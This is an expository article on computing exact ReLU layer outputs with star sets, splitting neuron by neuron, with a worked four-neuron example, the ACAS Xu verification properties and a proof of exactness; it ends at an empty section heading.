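# Computing the exact output of a ReLU layer on star sets by splitting neuron by neuron

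## Background: ReLU layers, star sets and exact reachability

Reachability analysis of a neural network means finding every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. The set might hold all the positions and speeds at which one aircraft can approach another, or all images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel. Such sets are infinite, so only a sample can be tested. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that good results on a large sample of inputs do not guarantee good results on the rest. A reachability method instead passes the whole input set through the network, layer by layer. If the resulting set contains no forbidden output, this proves that the network is safe on those inputs.

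A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. A ReLU layer (for "rectified linear unit") takes a vector $x$, applies an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a shift, and then replaces every negative entry with zero:

$$z = Wx + b, \qquad y_i = \max(0, z_i) \text{ for each } i.$$

Here $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $b$ is its bias vector. Each coordinate $i$ is one neuron, and $z_i$ is its pre-activation. The last layer of a network often leaves out the $\max$ step.

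### Exact and over-approximate output sets

An output set is exact if it contains every reachable output and no other point, assuming exact arithmetic. An over-approximation also contains every reachable output, but it may include points the network cannot produce. If an over-approximation does not intersect the forbidden region, the network is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of these spurious points. In Liu and colleagues' terms, both kinds of method are sound, because they report that a property holds only when it does. Only an exact method is also complete, meaning that it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

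A small network in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, by Tran, Musau and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. Its two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from 0 to 2. Two of its three hidden neurons have the outputs $h_1 = 2x_1 + 0.5$ and $h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, and the network's first output is $\max(0, -h_1 + h_3 - 0.5)$. Taken separately, $h_1$ lies between 0.5 and 4.5 and $h_3$ between 0 and 3.5. Combining the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_3$ gives an upper bound of 2.5 on the output. But $h_1$ is smallest when $x_1 = 0$ and $h_3$ is largest when $x_1 = 2$, so the two never occur together, and the true maximum is 0.5. An exact method can therefore prove that this output stays below 1, which the separate bounds cannot do.

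Exact reachability takes a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proves that checking a linear property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional problems. Exact sets are also useful to people who prefer approximations, because it is hard to tell how loose an approximation is without an exact set to compare it with.

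### Star sets

The exact method needs a way to store sets that survives both the affine map and the $\max$ step. A star set, or star, is a triple $(c, V, P)$ that stands for the points

$$\Theta = \{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre. The basis matrix $V$ has one row for each coordinate of the set and one column for each of the predicate variables $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$, which are the entries of $\alpha$. The predicate $P$ is the list of linear constraints $C\alpha \le d$. Some definitions allow other kinds of predicate, but a bounded star with linear constraints is always a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. $P$ defines a polytope in the small space of predicate variables, and $c$ and $V$ map it into the much larger space of neurons.

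The square $[-1,1]^2$ is the star with

$$c = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha_1 \le 1,\; -\alpha_1 \le 1,\; \alpha_2 \le 1,\; -\alpha_2 \le 1.$$

The same recipe turns any bounded polytope into a star, with $c$ equal to zero, $V$ equal to the identity matrix, and the polytope's inequalities as the predicate. The word "centre" is a little misleading, because $c$ can lie outside the set. For example, adding the constraint $\alpha_1 \ge 0.5$ to the square removes the origin from the set but leaves $c$ at the origin.

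Stars generalise zonotopes, which are affine images of a cube and so are always symmetric about their centre. Cutting a zonotope with a plane usually destroys this symmetry, so the result is no longer a zonotope. The exact method makes many such cuts, and cutting a star gives another star.

### The three operations

Applying $x \mapsto Wx + b$ to a star takes one line of algebra. Since $W(c + V\alpha) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)\alpha$, the image is the star

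$$(Wc + b,\; WV,\; P).$$

The predicate does not change at all. Take the square with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new centre is $(1, 0)$, the new basis matrix is $W$, and the four inequalities on $\alpha$ are unchanged. The resulting set is a diamond with corners at $(3,0)$, $(1,2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,-2)$.

Applying a matrix $W$ to a star set takes one matrix product. The same step is much harder for a polytope given by inequalities on $x$. If $W$ has an inverse, it is enough to substitute it into the inequalities, but consecutive layers often differ in width, and zeroing a coordinate is never invertible. The general procedure, which Liu and colleagues use in their implementation, converts the inequalities to a list of corners, maps every corner, and converts back. This list can be very long, since a cube in 50 dimensions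 has 100 faces but about $10^{15}$ corners.

The second operation is the intersection with a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a plane. Substituting $x = c + V\alpha$ into $Hx \le g$ gives

$$(HV)\alpha \le g - Hc,$$

which goes into the predicate as one more constraint. The centre and the basis matrix stay the same. To keep the part of the square where $x_1 \ge 0$, write the condition as $-x_1 \le 0$, so that $H = (-1, 0)$ and $g = 0$. The new constraint is $-\alpha_1 \le 0$, and the right half of the square remains. On the diamond the same cut is less obvious: $HV = (-1, -1)$ and $Hc = -1$, so the new constraint is $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 1$. It slices off the diamond's left tip.

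The third operation checks whether a star is empty, meaning that no $\alpha$ satisfies its predicate. One can check this with a linear program (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Standard LP solvers also detect when no point satisfies all the constraints. For example, if one cuts the square with $x_1 \ge 2$, the predicate contains both $\alpha_1 \le 1$ and $-\alpha_1 \le -2$. Adding these gives $0 \le -1$, so the star is empty.

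LPs also give the range of a neuron over a star. If $V_i$ is row $i$ of the basis matrix, the largest value of coordinate $i$ is $c_i$ plus the maximum of $V_i\alpha$ under the predicate. For the first coordinate of the diamond, $1 + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, the range is $-1$ to $3$. Other methods bound a neuron with less computation, at some loss of precision.

### Why an unstable neuron needs a cut

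Over a given star, a neuron is active if its pre-activation is never negative, inactive if it is never positive, and unstable if it takes both positive and negative values. ReLU leaves an active neuron's value unchanged and sets an inactive neuron's value to zero, which for a star means zeroing one entry of $c$ and one row of $V$. Both operations are affine, so a layer with no unstable neurons over a star acts on it as an affine map, and the output is a single star.

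These labels depend on both the neuron and the star. For example, the first coordinate of the diamond is unstable over the whole square of $\alpha$ values, but it is active over the half with $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, where its smallest value is 0.

No affine map can reproduce ReLU on an unstable neuron. An affine map sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. On the square, applying ReLU to the first coordinate sends $(-1,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$. An affine map that matched ReLU at these two points would send their midpoint $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0)$, but ReLU leaves it at $(0,0)$.

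The exact output of a ReLU layer on one star is sometimes a single star, but not always. Applying ReLU to both coordinates of the square $[-1,1]^2$ gives the smaller square $[0,1]^2$, which is a single star. A layer whose two neurons compute $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = -x_1$ first maps the same square to the segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. ReLU then bends this segment into an L that runs from $(0,1)$ to the origin and then to $(1,0)$. Because stars are convex, a single star containing both ends of the L would also contain their midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$, which is not reachable, so the exact output requires two stars.

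ReLU is affine on each side of $z_i = 0$. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) describes the negative branch as a projection to zero and the positive branch as no change. The exact method therefore splits the star at zero for each unstable neuron in turn and handles the two sides separately.

### Where the method comes from

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, showed that a ReLU layer turns a union of polyhedra into another union of polyhedra, and computed it by going through all $2^n$ sign patterns of a layer with $n$ neurons. On a random network with 3 inputs and 7 hidden layers of 7 neurons, the exact output set consisted of 1,250 polyhedra and took about 21 minutes to compute. (The paper's formula for mixed sign patterns prints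 $y = x$ where the derivation just above it has $y = P_h x$, with the inactive coordinates zeroed.) In 2019 Tran, Musau and colleagues replaced the sweep over patterns with a sequence of steps, one per neuron, but kept polyhedra. The star version followed in the same year, when Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, kept the neuron-by-neuron steps but replaced polyhedra with stars, mainly because affine maps of polyhedra are slow to compute. They borrowed stars from the verification of linear dynamical systems, where they originated in work by Duggirala and Viswanathan in 2016 and by Bak and Duggirala in 2017, according to the documentation of the software library LazySets. In that setting too, the centre and basis change as the system evolves while the predicate stays fixed. The soundness proofs in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification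 of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) use this property for the linear part of each layer, while the ReLU part is over-approximated.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Most measurements of the method use the neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives turning advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics, so its developers trained networks that take up less than 3 megabytes to replace the table. The networks only approximate the table, so someone has to check that their advice is still sensible.

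There are 45 networks, one for each combination of 5 previous advisories and 9 values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 5 inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs. The 5 outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

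*Reluplex* defined ten properties for these networks and tested each on the networks to which it applies:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result in *Reluplex* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500 | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 |
| φ2 | As in φ1 | Clear of conflict does not score highest | 36 | Holds on 1, fails on 35 |
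| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict does not score lowest | 42 | Holds on all |
| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Clear of conflict does not score lowest | 42 | Holds on all |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right scores lowest | 1 | Holds |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict scores lowest | 1 | Holds |
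| φ7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn scores lowest | 1 | Timeout |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left scores lowest | 1 | Fails |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left scores lowest | 1 | Holds |
| φ10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict scores lowest | 1 | Holds |

The failures of φ2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The failure of φ8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table.

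Property φ3 is an example of how to turn such a question into a computation on stars. It limits the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the angle to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with similar limits on the heading and the two speeds. The input set is therefore a five-dimensional box, which is a star with five predicate variables. The forbidden outputs are those where the clear-of-conflict score is no higher than any of the other four, a condition given by four linear inequalities. Once the output stars are known, the verifier intersects each one with these inequalities and checks whether the result is empty. Having only five predicate variables also keeps every LP small, which makes ACAS Xu an easier test than image networks, where each perturbed pixel can add a variable.

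Comparisons between published results need to account for differences in property numbering and in the set of networks tested. Tran, Musau and colleagues use the names φ1 and φ2 for the table's φ3 and φ4, while the 2019 star paper uses φ2 and φ3. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) ran the first four properties on all 45 networks, which gives 180 test instances, 15 more than in the table.

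## The procedure for one layer, worked by hand

The star method of Tran and colleagues applies a ReLU layer's weights and bias to the input star, finds the range of every neuron over the result, and then goes through the neurons one at a time. At each neuron, it leaves a star unchanged, sets one coordinate to zero, or splits the star in two. Tran and colleagues call this single-neuron step stepReLU, and they built the method into a software tool named NNV. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) still lists the exact method among the options of the tool's latest version. That paper uses slightly different notation, in which $c$ is the "anchor", the columns of $V$ are "generators", and the predicate is written $P\alpha \le q$.

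A layer with two inputs and four neurons is enough to show the whole procedure. Its input set is the square $[-1,1]^2$, and its pre-activations are

$$z_1 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1, \quad z_2 = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2, \quad z_3 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 0.5, \quad z_4 = 0.5\alpha_1 - 1.$$

### Weights, bias and ranges

In the star for this square, the inputs and the predicate variables coincide. Applying the weights and bias gives the star with

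$$c = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\1&1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the square's four inequalities on $\alpha$. The set now lies in four dimensions, but it is still a flat, two-dimensional sheet. Everything about neuron $i$ sits in the entry $c_i$ and the row $V_i$, since $z_i = c_i + V_i\alpha$.

Other linear layers work the same way. A convolution, for example, slides a small filter across an image. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) applies the filter with its bias to the centre and without its bias to each column of $V$, which corresponds to computing $Wc + b$ and $WV$ for a fully connected layer. Each pixel of the result then counts as one neuron.

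Next come the ranges. In general they require linear programs, but over the square each $\alpha_j$ runs freely from $-1$ to 1, so $z_i$ reaches $c_i$ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row $V_i$. For neuron 1 that is $-1 \pm 2$. The four ranges are:

| Neuron | Lowest value | Highest value | Status over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | Unstable |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | Unstable |
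| 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | Unstable |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Inactive |

No neuron is active over the whole square, although neuron 3 becomes active on part of it once the cuts begin.

### The step for one neuron

Let $M_i$ be the identity matrix with its $i$-th diagonal entry replaced by zero. Multiplying a vector by $M_i$ sets coordinate $i$ to zero and changes nothing else. For a star with centre $c$, basis matrix $V$ and predicate $C\alpha \le d$, the step for neuron $i$ has these outcomes:

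| Neuron $i$ over the star | Resulting centre and basis | Resulting predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Active | $c,\; V$ | $C\alpha \le d$ |
| Inactive | $M_i c,\; M_i V$ | $C\alpha \le d$ |
| Unstable, side $z_i \ge 0$ | $c,\; V$ | $C\alpha \le d$ and $-V_i\alpha \le c_i$ |
| Unstable, side $z_i \le 0$ | $M_i c,\; M_i V$ | $C\alpha \le d$ and $V_i\alpha \le -c_i$ |

The two new inequalities are $c_i + V_i\alpha \ge 0$ and $c_i + V_i\alpha \le 0$, rearranged to fit the form $C\alpha \le d$. The first adds the row $-V_i$ to $C$ and the entry $c_i$ to $d$, and the second adds the row $V_i$ and the entry $-c_i$.

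The ImageStars paper has about the smallest possible example. One pixel has the value $-1 + \alpha$, with $\alpha$ between $-2$ and 2, so it ranges from $-3$ to 1. The step cuts at $\alpha = 1$. For $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 the pixel keeps the value $-1 + \alpha$, and for $\alpha$ from $-2$ to 1 it becomes 0. (The paper prints the condition $\alpha \le 1$ for both sides; the positive side needs $\alpha \ge 1$.)

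On the negative side, the cut has to come before the projection, as it does in Bak and colleagues' pseudocode. If a program zeroes row $V_i$ first and then builds the constraint from that row, it gets $0 \le 0$, and the cut has no effect. In the example layer, this mistake at neuron 1 would keep the whole square on the negative side and set the first output to zero everywhere. The corner $\alpha = (1,1)$ would then give the point $(0, 0, 2.5, 0)$, which the layer cannot produce because its third output is 2.5 only when its first output is 1.

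The matrix $M_i$ is convenient notation, but a program doesn't need to multiply by it. With 50 neurons and five predicate variables, as in an ACAS Xu layer, computing $M_i V$ takes 12,500 multiplications, while overwriting one row of $V$ with zeros takes five assignments, plus one for the centre.

Tran and colleagues define the negative side by the strict inequality $z_i < 0$, whereas Bak and colleagues use $z_i \le 0$, which a predicate of the form $C\alpha \le d$ can store. Under the second definition, points with $z_i = 0$ belong to both sides. This does not change the output, since ReLU maps zero to zero on either side.

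### The four neurons in turn

Neuron 1 is unstable, with $V_1 = (1, 1)$ and $c_1 = -1$. The positive side keeps $c$ and $V$ and gains the constraint $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le -1$. In the plane of $\alpha$ it is a small triangle in the upper right corner of the square. The negative side gains $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$, and its centre and basis become

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\\1&1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

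Neuron 2 has $V_2 = (1, -1)$ and $c_2 = 0$ in both stars. Its line $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$ is the diagonal of the square and crosses both stars, so each splits again. The positive sides gain the constraint $-\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$. The negative sides gain the constraint $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0$, and their second row of $V$ becomes zero. The list now holds four stars.

Since $z_3 = z_1 + 1.5$, the two stars with $z_1 \ge 0$ have $z_3 \ge 1.5$ throughout, so neuron 3 is active and leaves them unchanged. On the two stars with $z_1 \le 0$, the value of $z_3$ ranges from $-1.5$ to $1.5$, so each splits in two. The positive side gets the constraint $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0.5$, and the negative side gets $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$. Together with the two unchanged stars, this makes six.

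Neuron 4 is inactive over the whole square, so the step sets $c_4$ and the fourth row of $V$ to zero in all six stars and adds no constraint.

Three unstable neurons have eight possible sign combinations, but the two with $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_3 \le 0$ never occur. The steps above follow Bak and colleagues, who check each neuron's sign over the current star when they reach that neuron. The pseudocode of Tran and colleagues computes all ranges once, before the first cut, and uses them for every star on the list. It would therefore cut all four stars at neuron 3 and produce two empty ones, which an implementation has to find and discard.

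That pseudocode also has an indexing error. It first lists the neurons whose lower bound is negative, because active neurons need no step. The loop over this list then passes the bounds of neuron $i$ to the step, instead of the bounds of the $i$-th neuron on the list. In the running layer these are the same, because every lower bound is negative and the list includes every neuron. But if an active neuron comes before an unstable one, the pseudocode as written can treat the unstable neuron as active and return a wrong set.

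### The six output stars

Each star below also has the four inequalities of the square as constraints. Signs are given only for $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, because $z_4$ is always negative. The centre and basis matrix of each star can be read from the formula for its points.

| Star | Signs | Added constraints | Output points $c + V\alpha$ | Shape of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Theta_1$ | + + + | $-\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le -1$; $-\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 0$ | $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1,\; \alpha_1-\alpha_2,\; \alpha_1+\alpha_2+0.5,\; 0)$ | Triangle |
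| $\Theta_2$ | + − + | $-\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le -1$; $\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le 0$ | $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1,\; 0,\; \alpha_1+\alpha_2+0.5,\; 0)$ | Segment |
| $\Theta_3$ | − + + | $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 1$; $-\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 0$; $-\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le 0.5$ | $(0,\; \alpha_1-\alpha_2,\; \alpha_1+\alpha_2+0.5,\; 0)$ | Pentagon |
| $\Theta_4$ | − − + | $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 1$; $\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le 0$; $-\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le 0.5$ | $(0,\; 0,\; \alpha_1+\alpha_2+0.5,\; 0)$ | Segment |
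| $\Theta_5$ | − + − | $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 1$; $-\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 0$; $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le -0.5$ | $(0,\; \alpha_1-\alpha_2,\; 0,\; 0)$ | Segment |
| $\Theta_6$ | − − − | $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le 1$; $\alpha_1-\alpha_2 \le 0$; $\alpha_1+\alpha_2 \le -0.5$ | $(0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$ | Point |

Written out in full, $\Theta_3$ is the star with

$$c = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\\1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\\1&1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad d = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\\1\\1\\0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

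All six predicates describe regions with positive area in the plane of $\alpha$, but the outputs differ in dimension because of the zeroed rows of $V$. $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_3$ still have two rows that point in different directions, so their outputs are two-dimensional. In $\Theta_2$ the remaining non-zero rows are both $(1,1)$, so its output is a segment. $\Theta_4$ and $\Theta_5$ have one non-zero row each, and $\Theta_6$ has none.

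The triangle $\Theta_1$ has corners at $(0,0,1.5,0)$, $(1,0,2.5,0)$ and $(0,1,1.5,0)$. The pentagon $\Theta_3$ has corners at the origin, $(0,0,1.5,0)$, $(0,1,1.5,0)$, $(0,2,0.5,0)$ and $(0,1.5,0,0)$. The two polygons share the edge from $(0,0,1.5,0)$ to $(0,1,1.5,0)$ and form a sheet folded along that edge. The other four stars add no new output points, because $\Theta_2$ is an edge of the triangle, $\Theta_4$ and $\Theta_5$ are edges of the pentagon, and $\Theta_6$ is one of the pentagon's corners.

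So describing this output set takes a minimum of two stars. The midpoint between the origin and $(1,0,2.5,0)$, which is $(0.5, 0, 1.25, 0)$, is unreachable because a first output of 0.5 requires $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1.5$ and therefore a third output of 2.

Discarding every star whose output has collapsed is safe here only because the line of neuron 2 is the diagonal of the square. Suppose instead that $z_2 = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - 1$. The first output is positive only where $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 > 1$. Everywhere in the square where this holds, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ is less than 1, so the second output is zero. The segment from $(0,0,1.5,0)$ to $(1,0,2.5,0)$ is then the only part of the output set with a positive first coordinate, and no two-dimensional star contains it. Even when a collapsed star adds no new outputs, its predicate still describes the inputs that produce those outputs.

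Two quick checks catch most mistakes here. First, the regions in the plane of $\alpha$ should cover the square and overlap only along their borders. Their areas are 0.25 each for $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$, 1.1875 each for $\Theta_3$ and $\Theta_4$, and 0.5625 each for $\Theta_5$ and $\Theta_6$, which add up to 4, the area of the square. Second, the formula for each region should match the layer's output at individual points. At $\alpha = (0.8, -0.4)$ the pre-activations are $(-0.6, 1.2, 0.9, -0.6)$, so the output is $(0, 1.2, 0.9, 0)$. The signs of the pre-activations correspond to $\Theta_3$, whose constraints this $\alpha$ satisfies and whose formula gives the same output.

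### Why the union is exact

Let $R_i$ be the map that replaces coordinate $i$ of a vector by $\max(0, x_i)$ and leaves the others unchanged. Applying $R_1$, then $R_2$, and so on up to $R_n$ gives the full ReLU of a layer with $n$ neurons. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara also write the layer as a composition of one-coordinate maps in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (2025).

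The steps can be applied one after another because each leaves the other neurons' coordinates unchanged. A cut changes only the predicate, and a projection changes only $c_i$ and row $V_i$. When we reach neuron $j$, $c_j$ and $V_j$ are therefore still the ones that the weights and bias produced, and $c_j + V_j\alpha$ is still the true pre-activation $z_j$. In the example layer, neurons 1 and 3 both depend on $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, but setting the first output to zero does not change the third row. Coordinates are combined only when the next layer applies its weights.

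The proof that the output stars are exact goes by induction over the neurons. Write $z(\alpha)$ for the vector of pre-activations at $\alpha$, and say that a star allows $\alpha$ if $\alpha$ satisfies its predicate. The claim is that two things hold after $k$ neurons:

1. The stars on the list together allow exactly those $\alpha$ that the input star allows.
2. If a star on the list with centre $c'$ and basis $V'$ allows $\alpha$, then $c' + V'\alpha = R_k \cdots R_1(z(\alpha))$.

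Before we process the first neuron, the list contains one star, the image of the input under the weights and bias. This star has the same predicate as the input, and its point at $\alpha$ is $z(\alpha)$, so both statements hold for $k = 0$.

Suppose they hold after $k$ neurons. Take any star on the list, any $\alpha$ that satisfies its constraints, and the corresponding point $x = c' + V'\alpha$. Coordinate $k+1$ of $x$ is still $z_{k+1}(\alpha)$.

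- If neuron $k+1$ is active over the star, then $x_{k+1} \ge 0$ and $R_{k+1}$ leaves $x$ as it is. The step leaves the star as it is, too.
- If the neuron is inactive, then $x_{k+1} \le 0$ and $R_{k+1}(x) = M_{k+1}x$. The new star's point at $\alpha$ is $M_{k+1}c' + M_{k+1}V'\alpha$, which is the same vector.
- If the neuron is unstable, $\alpha$ satisfies at least one of the inequalities $z_{k+1} \ge 0$ and $z_{k+1} \le 0$, so at least one of the two new stars allows it. On the positive side the argument for an active neuron applies, and on the negative side the argument for an inactive one.

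Each step only adds constraints, so it never allows an $\alpha$ that the old star did not allow. Both statements therefore hold after $k+1$ neurons. After all $n$ neurons, the output stars together contain exactly the vectors $\mathrm{ReLU}(z(\alpha))$ for all $\alpha$ that satisfy the input predicate, which is the image of the input star under the layer. If splits in earlier layers have produced several input stars, the argument applies to each of them separately.

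The proof also shows that the union stays exact if a program splits a star at a neuron that is in fact active, because the extra side allows either no $\alpha$ or only some with $z_i = 0$. Treating an unstable neuron as active or inactive breaks the second statement, so the result no longer holds. The sign test can therefore safely classify a stable neuron as unstable, but not the reverse.

The argument only needs an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately and is affine on each of finitely many intervals. Antal and colleagues use this to extend the exact method to all piecewise linear activation functions, cutting the star into one part for each interval. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a small factor $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero. The only change to the step is that the $i$-th diagonal entry of $M_i$ becomes $\gamma$. With $\gamma > 0$,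 the matrix is invertible and no piece loses a dimension. The example layer would still give six stars, all two-dimensional.

The proof does not require a bounded input set either, and Antal and colleagues apply the same exact steps to unbounded sets. If the input to the layer in the running example is the whole plane instead of the square, neuron 4 also becomes unstable, because $0.5\alpha_1 - 1$ is positive for $\alpha_1 > 2$. The output then consists of ten stars.

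### Why the order of the neurons does not matter

$c_j$ and $V_j$ do not change until neuron $j$ is processed, so all the cuts of a layer are known in advance. In the running example, the cuts lie along the lines $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$, $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = -0.5$. The line of neuron 4, $\alpha_1 = 2$, does not meet the square. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the places where a layer's slope can change as lying on a fixed arrangement of hyperplanes, one per neuron, with the layer affine on each of the cells between them. The cells are the same whatever order the lines are drawn in.

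The procedure finds these cells whatever order it processes the neurons in. Take two points in the input region at which no pre-activation is zero, so that each pre-activation is either positive or negative at each point. Each cut puts a point on the side that matches its sign for that neuron. If the two points agree in every sign, no cut separates them. If they differ at neuron $i$, either an earlier cut has already separated them or they are still in the same star when the procedure reaches neuron $i$. In the second case, the star contains points of both signs, so the neuron is unstable and the cut separates the two points. They therefore end in the same star exactly when all their signs agree, which does not depend on the order of the neurons.

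The argument covers every piece whose region has a non-empty interior. Depending on how its sign test handles zero, an implementation may also produce thin pieces, on which some pre-activation is zero throughout. In the splitting procedure, these are borders that neighbouring stars share. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* labels such sets separately by allowing 0 as a third sign.

The final centres and basis matrices do not depend on the order either, since each is the original with the rows of the inactive neurons set to zero. The constraint lists can differ, but only in redundant inequalities, so the regions are the same. In the order 1, 2, 3, the star $\Theta_1$ has no constraint for neuron 3, which was already active when the procedure reached it. If neuron 3 goes first, $\Theta_1$ gets the constraint $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0.5$ and later the stronger $-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2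 \le -1$. $\Theta_5$ and $\Theta_6$ then need no constraint for neuron 1, because $z_3 \le 0$ implies $z_1 \le -1.5$.

The amount of work also depends on the order of the neurons. Every cut adds one star to the list, so any order needs exactly five cuts to get from one star to six, provided the sign tests are exact. But the order changes how often the procedure visits a star without cutting it. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the list holds one, two, four and six stars when the procedure reaches each neuron, which makes 13 visits. In the order 4, 3, 1, 2, it holds one, one, two and three, which makes 7. Most of the saving comes from neuron 4, which needs one projection at the start instead of six at the end. In general, processing a layer's inactive neurons before making any cuts reduces the work.

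### What one split costs

Like any cut with a halfspace, a split gives each half the original star's constraints plus one more, and adds no variables. The program also needs a second copy of $c$ and $V$, because the two halves will have different rows set to zero. Bak and colleagues copy the whole star.

A slanted cut can turn into a very simple constraint. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Differing Layers*, works through a cut on a tilted star. She takes a rectangle, turns it by 45 degrees, shifts it, and keeps the part with $x_1 + x_2 \le 3$. In terms of the predicate variables, this condition becomes $1.41421\,\alpha_1 \le 2.58579$. The second variable drops out, because the cut happens to run parallel to one side of the turned rectangle. (The printed right-hand side of the new predicate has six entries for five rows; one of the 1s is superfluous.)

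Each neuron adds at most one constraint to a star, so the number of constraints grows at most linearly with the number of neurons the star has passed. Tran and colleagues use this to show that if the input star has $p$ constraints and $m$ variables and the network has $N$ ReLU neurons, every output star has at most $N + p$ constraints, still in $m$ variables. Testing an output star against a forbidden region with $s$ inequalities means checking whether at most $N + p + s$ constraints have a common solution. For an ACAS Xu network with a box as its input set, $p = 10$, $m = 5$ and $N = 300$, so each output star has at most 310 constraints in five variables. Testing it against property φ3, which has four inequalities, involves at most 314 constraints.

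The over-approximate method in the same paper never splits, so it keeps a single star. At each unstable neuron, it adds a variable for the neuron's output and three constraints that confine this output to a triangle around the ReLU curve. For the same network, this can lead to 305 variables and 910 constraints. The exact method's linear programs stay much smaller, but there may be very many of them.

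The same numbers determine how much memory each copy of a star takes. In an ACAS Xu layer, $c$ has 50 entries and $V$ has 250. A predicate with 310 constraints takes 1,860 numbers, six per constraint, so constraints make up most of a copy in the later layers. Within one layer, the centres and basis matrices of a star's pieces differ only in which rows are zero, so a program could save some memory by storing $c$ and $V$ once and keeping a list of zeroed rows for each piece.

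Many of the constraints are also redundant. $\Theta_5$ has seven, but its region is a triangle with corners $(-0.25,-0.25)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0.5,-1)$, which needs only three: $-\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$ and $-\alpha_2 \le 1$. The published procedure does not remove the other four, so every later piece of $\Theta_5$ keeps them.

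## Deciding a neuron's sign with linear programs

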